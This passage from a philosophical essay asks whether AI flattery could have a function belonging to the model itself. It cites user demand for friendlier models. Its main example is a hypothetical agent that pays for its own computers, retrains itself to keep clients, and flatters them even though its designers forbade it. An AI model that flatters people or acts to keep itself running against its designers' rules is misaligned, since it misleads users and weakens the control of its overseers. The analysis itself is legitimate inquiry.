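This is compatible with the view that the model's purposes are human, because a function can be unintended without being the system's own. Nobody intended spider webs to catch flies, but that function still comes from the spider. The flattery's function would have come from many small human judgments, even though none of the people who made them was trying to produce a flatterer.

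### What would make a function the system's own?

On the organizational account, flattery would have a function for the model itself only if it helped maintain a self-maintaining system that in turn maintained the flattery. Something a little like this may already happen. Users return to agreeable models, and the money they bring in pays for computers and more training. The Decoder reports that OpenAI later gave GPT-5 a warmer tone because users missed the friendliness of the older GPT-4o.

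The company maintains the model. Its staff pay for the electricity, replace broken machines and decide what to train next, and the stored model would last just as well if it flattered no one. If flattery helps to sustain anything, it sustains the company, so any intrinsic function of flattery would be for the company, not the model.

An AI system's function would be its own, or intrinsic, only if the system depended on its own work to continue, had different parts that helped to maintain one another, and responded when its survival was in danger. Imagine an agent that writes advertisements and uses its earnings to rent the computers it runs on. It moves to new machines when old ones fail, and retrains itself when clients start to leave. If it runs out of money, the rental company deletes it. Suppose its clients pay it partly because it flatters them. The flattery then helps to maintain the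 system that produces it, so it has an intrinsic function in that system, even if the agent's designers had forbidden flattery.

The agent would still need people to make its chips and generate its electricity, but that wouldn't disqualify it, since a bulldog needs people too. But if the agent's owner paid the rent regardless of what it earned, the flattery might please clients or make money for the owner, but it wouldn't help keep the agent going.

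AI systems that help build their successors might one day meet the condition over several versions, as a warbler's nest does over generations. The models in Anthropic's incidents were not close to meeting it. They spent many hours on exercises that others had set, and nothing in the company's assessment suggests that this work helped keep them running.
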